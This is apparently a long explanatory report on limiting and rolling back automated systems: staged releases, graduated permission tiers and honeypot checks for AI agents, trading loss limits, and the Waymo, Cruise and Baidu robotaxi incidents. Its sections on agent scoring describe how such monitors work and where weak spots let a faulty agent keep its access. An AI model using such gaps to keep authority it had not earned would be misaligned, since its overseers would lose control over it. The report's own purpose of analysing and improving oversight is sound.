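Software companies often update a product through a staged release, in which the new version receives a small share of the traffic while the old version handles the rest. The share grows in steps if the new version performs well, and all traffic automatically returns to the old version if it doesn't. AI agents, trading programs and driverless cars can also gain or lose authority based on their results, although a person often makes the decision.

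### Staged release and rollback

The documentation of Flagger, an open-source release tool, includes an example with specific thresholds:

1. Flagger sends 10% of requests to the new version and checks it every minute.
2. The new version passes if at least 99% of its requests succeed and 99% of its responses take no more than half a second.
3. After each pass, its share rises by ten percentage points, up to 50%. If it passes there too, it replaces the old version.
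4. After five failed checks, all requests go back to the old version.

A good version can finish in about five minutes. A version that fails every check also lasts about five minutes but handles only a tenth of the requests in that time. Like the circuit breaker settings described earlier, these checks would miss a refund agent that responds promptly but makes bad decisions.

The retailer could use the same steps with its own accuracy measurements. Suppose a new version of the agent makes twice as many mistakes and starts with 10% of requests. CUSUM still needs about 450 decisions to detect the problem, which now takes four and a half days instead of half a day. Either way, the new version makes about 22 extra mistakes before detection. But if outcomes take three weeks to arrive, it makes about 105 extra mistakes before the first outcome arrives, compared with 1,050 after a full release.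 Both versions also handle the same week's requests, so a change in the mix of cases is less likely to be mistaken for a fault in the new version.

Rare problems can get through every stage of a staged release. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo released a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A year later NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Perhaps too few of the updated cars met a stopped school bus during those 12 days for the problem to show.

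### Graduated permissions for AI agents

Staged release judges a version of the software. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that keeps judging the agent after release and changes its permissions accordingly. A program scores the agent's last 50 actions from 0 to 100. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score determines the agent's tier:

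| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with review only afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To enter a higher tier, it must score at least five points above that tier's lower limit throughout the window of 50 actions. The system automatically and immediately demotes an agent if its score falls below the tier's range, its safety score drops below a separate floor, or the system detects an attempt to hijack it with planted instructions. Software outside the agent enforces the tier, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

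A serious decline in one measure can barely change the weighted score. Suppose the refund agent scores 95 on every measure and its accuracy then falls to 85%. The total drops 2.5 points to 92.5, so the agent keeps full access while making three times as many mistakes. If every decision were wrong and the other scores stayed at 95, the total would be 71.25 and the agent would still be in the Trusted tier. AWS prevents this for safety by setting a separate minimum safety score, and the retailer would need a minimum for accuracy too.

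Staff can also lower an agent's safety score by rejecting its proposed actions. If they reject 30% of them, the score can't exceed 70. But staff review a top-tier agent's actions only after it takes them, so they may have few proposals to reject.

AWS addresses the shortage of known outcomes by mixing "honeypots" into live traffic. These are artificial cases for which the correct sequence of tool calls is already known. For example, the retailer could submit a claim with a forged receipt and check whether the agent tries to pay it. The result is immediate, but the test covers only the kinds of fraud that staff have thought to imitate.

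When safety falls below its minimum, the system also reinstalls the last stable version of the agent. This helps if an update caused the problem. But if a courier has changed the format of its records, the old version will probably make the same mistakes, and only the narrower permissions will give any protection.

Restoration is a weak point in the design. An agent on probation can only read and list, and 50 good actions of that kind reveal little about whether it should issue refunds. A busy agent could also complete them within an hour.

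Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, proposes a slower process that keeps a person in charge of promotion. The document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It gives an agent five separate scores between 0 and 1, with a recommended starting value of 0.5:

- Self-assessment is how well the agent's stated confidence matches whether the policy software permits its actions.
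- Judgment is whether the agent asks for human help at the right moments, based on what the person then decides.
- Effectiveness is the share of sessions in which the agent reaches its declared goal.
- Precision is how rarely it has to undo its own actions.
- Adaptability is how often it finds a permitted alternative after a refusal.

Operators can set a minimum for each score, so a strong result on one doesn't make up for a weak result on another. In Sato's example, an agent needs at least 0.80 for judgment and 0.70 for self-assessment, among other conditions, before it can adjust important network routes. High scores lead only to a recommendation to increase the agent's authority, which a person must approve. Operators may automate reductions in authority when the evidence is strongly negative.

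Several of these scores could reward the wrong behaviour. A refund agent that pays a fraudster and closes the case raises its effectiveness score because it has reached its goal. If it later notices the mistake and reverses the payment, its precision score falls. Self-assessment has a similar gap because it depends on whether a rule permitted the action, not whether the action was right.

An inactive agent's score also drifts back towards the starting value, so an agent can't keep a high score through past work alone. But if low scores drift up too, an agent suspended with a score of 0.2 would recover towards 0.5 without doing anything.

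Both schemes are designs. AWS gives no results from a live agent, and the IETF has not adopted Sato's draft as a standard. Neither scheme has theorems like those on performance budgets, so the tier boundaries and score thresholds depend on the judgment of whoever chose them.

### Limits on automated trading

Financial firms have limited automated decisions for much longer, and regulators require some of the limits. The US market access rule, which took full effect in 2011, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 limit how many messages a trading program may send. After a set number of repeated trades, the firm's system must disable the program until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

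Most of these caps stay the same however well the program performs, but a loss limit stops a program once it has lost a certain amount of money. Loss limits suit trading because a firm can estimate its losses within seconds.

False alarms are still a problem. Suppose a program breaks even on average and its daily results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1 million. A $2 million loss limit would stop it by chance on about 11 of the 250 trading days in a year. A $4 million limit would do so about once in 60 years but would let a faulty program lose twice as much.

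The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its software wasn't AI, but the case shows what can happen when a limit exists and nothing enforces it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight was introducing new code for orders from retail investors, and a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, the new orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, it made over four million trades. Knight ended up with net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some shares and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others.

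The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders when the account reached it. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight lost about 7% of the positions' value, so at the same rate it would have lost about $140,000 if trading had stopped at $2 million.

Knight's systems also sent staff 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too. A rollback is therefore safe only if the old software can handle the requests it will receive.

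Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days. But the new orders didn't begin until 1 August, so the staged installation gave no evidence of how the servers would handle them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating the market access rule. Cancelling all outstanding orders would have stopped new trades, but Knight would still have had to sell or buy back the shares it had already traded.

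Existing trading rules generally apply to AI agents that place orders, because they cover automated trading whatever method a program uses. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, added a discussion of AI agents to its annual oversight report in December 2025. It suggested that firms consider ways to restrict what agents can do, but set no numerical limits.

### How California restricted Waymo

The best-documented recent throttle on a deployed AI agent is the restriction on freeway driving by Waymo's driverless taxis. People at the company, and then at the state regulator, made the main decisions.

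Waymo expanded onto freeways in stages. In November 2025 it offered freeway routes in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, starting with riders who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

The first recorded problems with closed freeways came the following April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Cars drove past signs closing the entry ramps and into planned construction zones. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars handled closures.

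On 28 April 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles. A California State Assembly background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), calls them the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict where, how fast and in what weather it operates, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In 2023, by contrast, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. Local emergency officials can also close an area to automated vehicles, and companies then have two minutes from receiving the message to direct their cars to leave.

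On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said in its filing that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. A recall of driverless cars can be just a software update, and the new version was meant to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when a car might be in one.

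Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report the return until 29 July, so the return may have been gradual.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to a recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

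On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order became public on 17 November. Waymo said it had also paused freeway trips in its other markets to evaluate its performance. It continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

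The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", a DMV spokesperson said in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall of its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month it was still working on a fix.

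### Detection delay in the Waymo case

The interval between the first incident and the response varied widely.

| Incidents | Response | Delay from first incident |
|---|---|---|
| Six in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Waymo's committee begins its review | 9 days |
| Seven in the Bay Area, 18 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving | 1 day |
| Eight from 1 October to 6 November | Waymo updates its software | Up to 36 days |
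| The same eight, and three on 9 November | The DMV bans freeway driving | Up to 41 days |

Waymo responded fastest when many cars failed at once. The autumn incidents were more spread out, and each may have looked minor. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, while the DMV called them recurring. The DMV's description fits the record better, since 11 incidents followed two earlier rounds of restrictions and fixes. But outsiders don't know how many miles the cars drove on freeways, so they can't tell whether the failure rate had risen since the summer or the cars were just driving more.

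Counting cars can also be misleading. Five incidents happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November. Cars with the same software probably made the same mistake at the same set of cones, so seven incidents in one day may contain little more information about the failure rate than one, although they put more workers at risk. A simple automatic rule could limit such clusters by keeping the fleet off a stretch of freeway once one car has entered a closed lane there, until somebody has checked it.

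None of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or injury, so the DMV acted on near misses. A trigger based on crashes would have left the cars on the freeway longer, possibly until one hit a worker. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average across all its driving and doesn't show how safe the cars are around people working in a closed lane.

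Outsiders can judge the delay only for the incidents they know about. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, criticised Waymo for making quick fixes before it declared a recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asks how many other problems received such a fix without a recall or a news story, and whether Waymo reports these fixes to the federal regulator. If an operator can throttle and restore its own agent without telling anyone, the regulator may not learn of a problem until the third failure.

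Showing that a fix has worked also takes time. Waymo had eight incidents in 37 days, or about one every four and a half days. If incidents were independent, it would need about 28 days without one, at the same scale of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had at least halved. If they came in clusters, it would need longer. In June, only nine days passed between the first software updates and the first return to freeways. Live driving would have shown little in that time, though Waymo could have tested known situations in simulation or on a closed track.

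The DMV's order still lets Waymo collect evidence by testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. These tests resemble the trial requests of a half-open circuit breaker, except that a person is ready to take over. But if the test cars drove a tenth as much as the commercial fleet had, they would take about nine months to match the fleet's 28 days of driving.

### Restricting freeways or withdrawing the fleet

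A freeway ban disrupts service much less than withdrawing every car. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas. Passengers in those five can still take slower routes on ordinary streets. The ban also keeps the cars from driving at high speeds near road workers, the combination that concerned the DMV.

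Freeways make a practical boundary because they are marked on the map, so a car can avoid them even if its software can't recognise a construction zone. Waymo's narrower measures depended more on identifying where the closures were, so they were of little use when the software missed one. In June the company introduced changes to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and in November it tried to reduce exposure to closed lanes, but cars still drove into them.

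Waymo faced a similar choice over flooded roads. While it worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. Restrictions based on weather are less precise than those based on road type, because rain can start during a trip and water can remain on the road after it stops.

Narrowing the operating domain protects people only if the fault is confined to the part the operator removes. Waymo's difficulties appear to extend beyond freeways. On 19 November it filed a second recall, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. Waymo had finished installing a fix by 6 November. The school bus violations also happened on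 ordinary roads. In all these situations, a temporary sign or a person's signal overrides the normal rules of the road.

These may be separate software faults, and lower speeds on city streets reduce the danger from some of them. If they share a cause, however, the freeway ban still leaves affected cars driving on city streets. The DMV could then use its new powers to reduce Waymo's speed or fleet size on city streets before resorting to a full suspension.

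## Incidents in which the fallback did the harm

The freeway ban slows some of Waymo's trips, a small drawback for a safety measure. Other fallbacks have injured a pedestrian, blocked city streets and turned a minor computer fault into a worldwide stoppage.

### The Cruise taxi that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no passengers. It braked hard but hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath. Almost immediately, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

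The car's fallback was to pull over. According to Cruise, the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it headed for the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Because of a mapping error, the software did not register that the car was already in that lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

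| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane; braking now would have avoided her |
| −0.3 | The software correctly identifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already moving |
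| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the taxi into a mode that slows it to a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The software judged the type of collision from what it had tracked just beforehand, when the pedestrian was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors. The fallback used the same picture of the surroundings as normal driving, which showed nobody under the car. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never recognised them as part of a person.

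The investigators found no broken hardware or software malfunction, so a trigger based on detecting faulty parts would not have activated. The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because it detected wheel slip, a much cruder measurement that doesn't require the software to recognise a pedestrian. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion, which made a wheel spin, and the car slowed to a stop without identifying the cause. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

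The car also stood still for only a twentieth of a second, too short a time for a person to intervene. Koopman recommends that after any collision, the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car. He suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly.

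The people responsible for the fleet were slow to learn what had happened. Remote staff in Arizona had seen and heard the collision, but Cruise first logged it as minor and took two hours to raise it to the most serious level. More than six hours after the crash, its crisis team established that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise kept its other taxis running. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging. A rule that paused the fleet after any collision with a pedestrian could have worked within minutes, because nobody would have had to know about the dragging first.

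### Waymo taxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

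Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an ordinary Saturday brings 4 requests a minute, and staff can answer 100. They appear to have an enormous margin. During the blackout, requests rise to 120 a minute:

(120 − 100) × 30 minutes = 600 requests waiting after half an hour

A car that requests help at that point waits six minutes. If requests then drop to 80 a minute, staff need another half hour to clear the queue.

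A small team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times, but a blackout makes many of them need it at once. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. They were harmless for a few cars but became an obstruction once the fleet had grown.

Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars when a district has lost power, so that they can cross junctions more decisively. In the invented example, cutting confirmation requests by a sixth would prevent a queue. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks in unusual traffic. The 7,000 successful crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without those checks, because Waymo hasn't said how many crossings involved a confirmation or how many cars got stuck. Another remedy is to have the cars wait at the kerb, where a six-minute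 wait inconveniences only the passenger, rather than in a junction, where it can hold up other traffic.

The order in which staff answer requests matters too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If ten are stuck in a line and the front one is last in the queue for help, none can move until staff answer the tenth request. Smith suspects that the industry lacks good systems for sorting requests when there are too many, and that this can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. He also suggests that the power cut might have interrupted the wireless links to the cars, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account doesn't address either possibility.

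### Baidu's taxis in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of taxis at 100 or more. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis.

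The cause of the Wuhan outage is still uncertain eight months later. Police suspected a "system failure". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose taxi stopped on an elevated ring road. About half an hour later, an automated message in the car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. If so, the cars' fallback may have been to stop wherever they were when the connection failed. 凤凰网's July commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents this as fact but gives no source.

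The passenger's account is consistent with Zhu's explanation, though it is only one person's experience. His taxi left the main carriageway after the in-car emergency system responded, so it could apparently still drive. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April that the official findings would become public. As of September, Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The Wuhan incident is therefore a probable example of a harmful fallback, whereas Cruise and Waymo have each confirmed the main facts of their incidents.

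Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars across China, according to unnamed sources cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by The Star. Local governments had to review their own programmes. The freeze kept companies from adding cars or entering new cities, but Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

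The national review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's taxis reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers, and by August passengers could book them again in a few outer districts. Starting on simpler roads limits the harm if the problem returns. But outsiders cannot tell whether Baidu has removed the cause, whereas California requires Waymo to prove it has a fix before returning to freeways.

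### Common-cause failure

Backups are worth most when they fail for different reasons from the thing they back up. Suppose the refund retailer's agent is unusable on one day in 100, and so are the old rules. If the two fail independently, both are unusable on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose that on one day in 1,000 the courier sends corrupted records, which disable both. The chance of losing both on a given day becomes:

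0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

That is about once every two and a half years. Making the rules ten times as reliable in other respects would extend the interval only to about 2.7 years, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the courier. The retailer would gain far more from a fallback that didn't use those records, such as holding requests until the courier had corrected them.

In the Cruise crash, the shared part was the software's view of the surroundings. In San Francisco, many cars shared one team of remote staff. In Wuhan, the shared part was probably a network connection or central computer. A test on a single car with a working link to a rested remote worker would probably have missed the San Francisco and Wuhan problems.

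Distance travelled is a poor measure of the risk that a central failure will strand many cars at once. Baidu reports more than 240 million kilometres of fully driverless travel, which would help in assessing the risk of ordinary crashes, since each kilometre is another chance to have one. But a failure of central equipment stops every car that depends on it, however few kilometres each has driven. Doubling the fleet could double the number of stranded cars without making the failure more frequent.

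### A floor under the minimal risk condition

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE that defines the levels of driving automation. It means the stopped state that a car should reach when it can't continue. Despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, as Koopman notes. A car stopped in a fast lane may meet the definition if continuing to drive would have been riskier.

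Smith has argued for four years that J3016 should set a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. He connects this to the difference between level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and level 4, where the car must manage without one within its operating domain. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help, or if it reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label.

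Smith's argument is persuasive because a car that can't leave a traffic lane without help still depends on a person, even if that person is hundreds of miles away. He says with regret that "minimal" may soon become "mitigated". The new name would be more accurate, but it would also apply to almost any stop that was slightly safer than carrying on.

In August 2026 China published its first legally binding safety standard for cars at levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026). Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, explained its fallback rules in an interview with the news agency Xinhua, carried in 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). A level 3 car should aim to stop at the side of the road, out of the way of traffic. A level 4 car has a stricter aim, to stop in a safe area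 where it doesn't obstruct traffic. Sun described these as aims, so the standard may still accept a stop in the lane when a car can't reach a safer place.

The July commentary on Wuhan adds that, under the final draft, a car must use its own systems to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance. This rule would apply to a car that stops in the road because it has lost its network. China is also discussing a change to its road safety law. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) links the proposal to the Wuhan stoppage and reports that the proposal includes duties for manufacturers.

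The Cruise crash shows a weakness in a minimum safety rule that covers only where a car stops. Cruise's software moved the car to get it out of the way, and a simple ban on stopping in traffic would have further favored moving. A better rule would also limit when a car may move. After a collision, the car should stay where it is until somebody has checked around and under it. In other cases, it should leave the lane if it can. The Cruise taxi could have followed that rule despite its faulty view of the surroundings, because it had detected a collision and was wrong only about the type.

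Staying in the lane after a collision also has risks, and incident reports don't show how they compare with the risks of pulling over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 minor collisions, and that a second vehicle hits 2% of the cars that stay in the lane but only 0.5% of those that pull over. Pulling over would prevent 15 further crashes. If one car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, that case would get heavy news coverage, while the 15 prevented crashes would go unreported. The dragging might still outweigh the prevented crashes, but an operator needs figures for both to decide. Cruise's published findings don't include how many times its cars had pulled over safely after a collision.

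### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Some engineers think the best way to prevent such incidents is to have fewer fallbacks. In a 2019 article for AWS, Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses them. He defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result. Retrying doesn't count, and neither does failover, which means switching to another copy of the same thing. Moving a conversation to another company's model is therefore a fallback, while moving it to the same model on another server is failover.

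Gabrielson's first example is a program that fails to get the memory it needs. A programmer could add a fallback that uses disk space instead, which is slower. But the memory request probably failed because the whole machine was short of memory, and it is hard to recreate that condition at exactly the right moment in a test. Other programs may also be using the disk heavily, in which case the fallback slows them down too. A fallback is usually worse in some way than the main method, since otherwise the program would use it all the time, and it starts when something else has already gone wrong.

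Fallback code may also go unused for years. By the time it is needed, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works, and any mistake in it has gone unnoticed.

His main example is an outage at Amazon in about 2001. The company had started showing up-to-date shipping speeds for every product on its website. The figures came from a supply-chain database that couldn't keep up with the website's traffic, so each web server kept recent answers in a cache. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole site went down because the web servers were waiting for the database. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped work because they used the same database.

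Without the fallback, product pages would have shown no shipping speeds. A hypothetical example shows why an ordinary test would have missed the danger. Suppose 100 web servers each need 100 shipping speeds a second, and each server gets 95 of them from its own cache.

| Failed caches | Database queries per second | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | – |
| One | 595 | 19% more |
| All 100 | 10,000 | 20 times as many |

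In a test that switched off only one cache, the fallback would have worked perfectly. In ContinuityBench, forwarding conversations also worked well until 100 of them moved to the substitute model at once.

Gabrielson recommends several alternatives:

- Engineers can spend the effort on making the main system more reliable.
- A service can return an error and let the program that called it decide what to do, for example by trying again later.
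- A system can send out data before anyone needs it. AWS gives its servers login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a short interruption in deliveries does no harm.
- A service can run both methods all the time and choose between their answers at random. The second method then gets constant use, and Gabrielson no longer calls it a fallback.

Driverless taxis would benefit from receiving instructions for handling a lost connection before the trip begins, because they can't request them once the connection is gone. Black-Box Simplex similarly stores a safe plan before letting the agent act.

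The article is an experienced engineer's argument, with no count of how often fallbacks helped or did harm. AWS doesn't apply its advice everywhere, since the company's guidance for AI agents recommends a chain of alternative models. A web service can also go without a fallback more easily than many agents can, because a missing shipping speed is only a small inconvenience.

Circuit breakers, which cut off a failing service, can also make a failure bigger. Brooker, in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, gives the example of a database split into three parts by the first letter of each customer's name. If each part gets a third of the requests and one part fails completely, a breaker set to trip when 30% of requests fail would cut off all three parts, including the two that work. A breaker with AWS's sample setting of 50% would not trip at all. The refund retailer would have the same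 problem if its agent went wrong only on orders from one courier. A separate trigger for each courier would let the agent keep handling the other orders, but each trigger would be based on fewer decisions.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A queue can survive after the event that created it has ended. In the invented Waymo example, 600 requests were waiting when the rate dropped from 120 a minute to 80. Staff could answer 100, so the queue should have cleared in half an hour. But suppose that each car sends its request again if it has no answer after five minutes. The wait is already six minutes, so every car now asks twice:

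80 new requests + 80 repeats = 160 a minute

Staff can answer only 100 requests a minute. About half of those answers go to cars that have already had one, which leaves about 50 useful answers a minute for 80 cars that need help. The queue keeps growing, although the same staff could have handled 80 requests a minute before the blackout. Waymo hasn't reported that its cars repeated their requests, so this may not have happened in San Francisco. But repeated requests could cause the spiralling delays that Smith describes.

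*Metastability and Distributed Systems*, by Brooker, describes how a brief fault or burst of traffic can leave a computer service stuck. A queue forms, and programs that use the service give up before their answers arrive. Their requests stay in the queue while new ones keep coming, so the service works at full speed on answers that no program is waiting for any more. This can happen without broken hardware or a software bug. Brooker takes the name for this state, a metastable failure, from a paper by Bronson and colleagues, who found that such failures had caused outages lasting from minutes to hours at large internet companies.

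Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop as the root cause, rather than the event that started it. If Waymo's engineers had dealt only with power cuts, a big concert or a flood could have produced the same queue. To break the loop, an operator has to remove requests faster than they arrive. Restarting a system often works because it empties the queue. In the taxi example, software could merge repeated requests from the same car, which would bring the rate back to 80 a minute and let the queue clear as expected.

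Features that help in normal operation can make this kind of failure more likely. Brooker gives the example of retries. Most small faults are brief, so retrying lowers the daily error rate, and a team that watches only that rate will conclude that more retries are better. But during an overload, retries multiply the traffic. This also caused the crash in ContinuityBench, where 100 conversations kept retrying in sync.

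Brooker is wary of solutions that switch to different rules during an overload, because a system with several modes is harder to understand. Gabrielson's objection to fallbacks is similar. Both work at AWS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between engineers at unrelated companies, but Bronson and colleagues give similar warnings about features meant to improve reliability.

### When a fallback is unavoidable

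Returning an error is a reasonable response only if whoever receives it can wait. A driverless taxi travelling at 60 mph, an aircraft about to land, and an insulin pump whose sensor has failed at night all need a fallback, even if it is worse than the normal way of operating.

Gabrielson accepts that a fallback is sometimes necessary. When an airport's departure boards fail, staff have to write the flights on whiteboards because passengers still need to find their gates, even though whiteboards are hard to read and keep up to date. If a fallback is essential, he advises using it as often as possible in normal operation, until it is as dependable as the main system.

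Using fallback code regularly tests it and can expose faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Running the two commercial cooling plants on the ordinary rules every second day, whatever the conditions, tested those rules thoroughly, though unintentionally. People need practice for similar reasons, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

Tests of a fallback need to include the kinds of trouble that would trigger it, such as a collision that the software has misread, even if the system performs the same action routinely. Cruise's software had probably pulled over many thousands of times, because robotaxis do so whenever they pick up or drop off a passenger. In this incident, pulling over went wrong because there was a person under the car.

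Using a fallback regularly doesn't guarantee that it has enough capacity either. If Amazon had switched off one cache a day for practice, the database would probably have handled the extra load each time, but it would still have locked up when all the caches failed together. Limiting direct queries to fewer than the database could handle would have kept the warehouses working, though most product pages would have appeared without shipping speeds. The equivalent for remote staff is to rehearse with hundreds of simulated cars requesting help at once, and to set a rule for what a car does when nobody answers.

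The refund retailer could keep its old rules in use by letting them decide a random tenth of requests. At their usual accuracy, this would cause about three extra mistakes a day. Running the rules silently alongside the agent would measure their accuracy without adding those mistakes, but it wouldn't show whether they could still issue a payment. If the bank had changed its payment system since the agent took over, using them on live requests would reveal the problem while the agent could still handle the other 900 requests that day.
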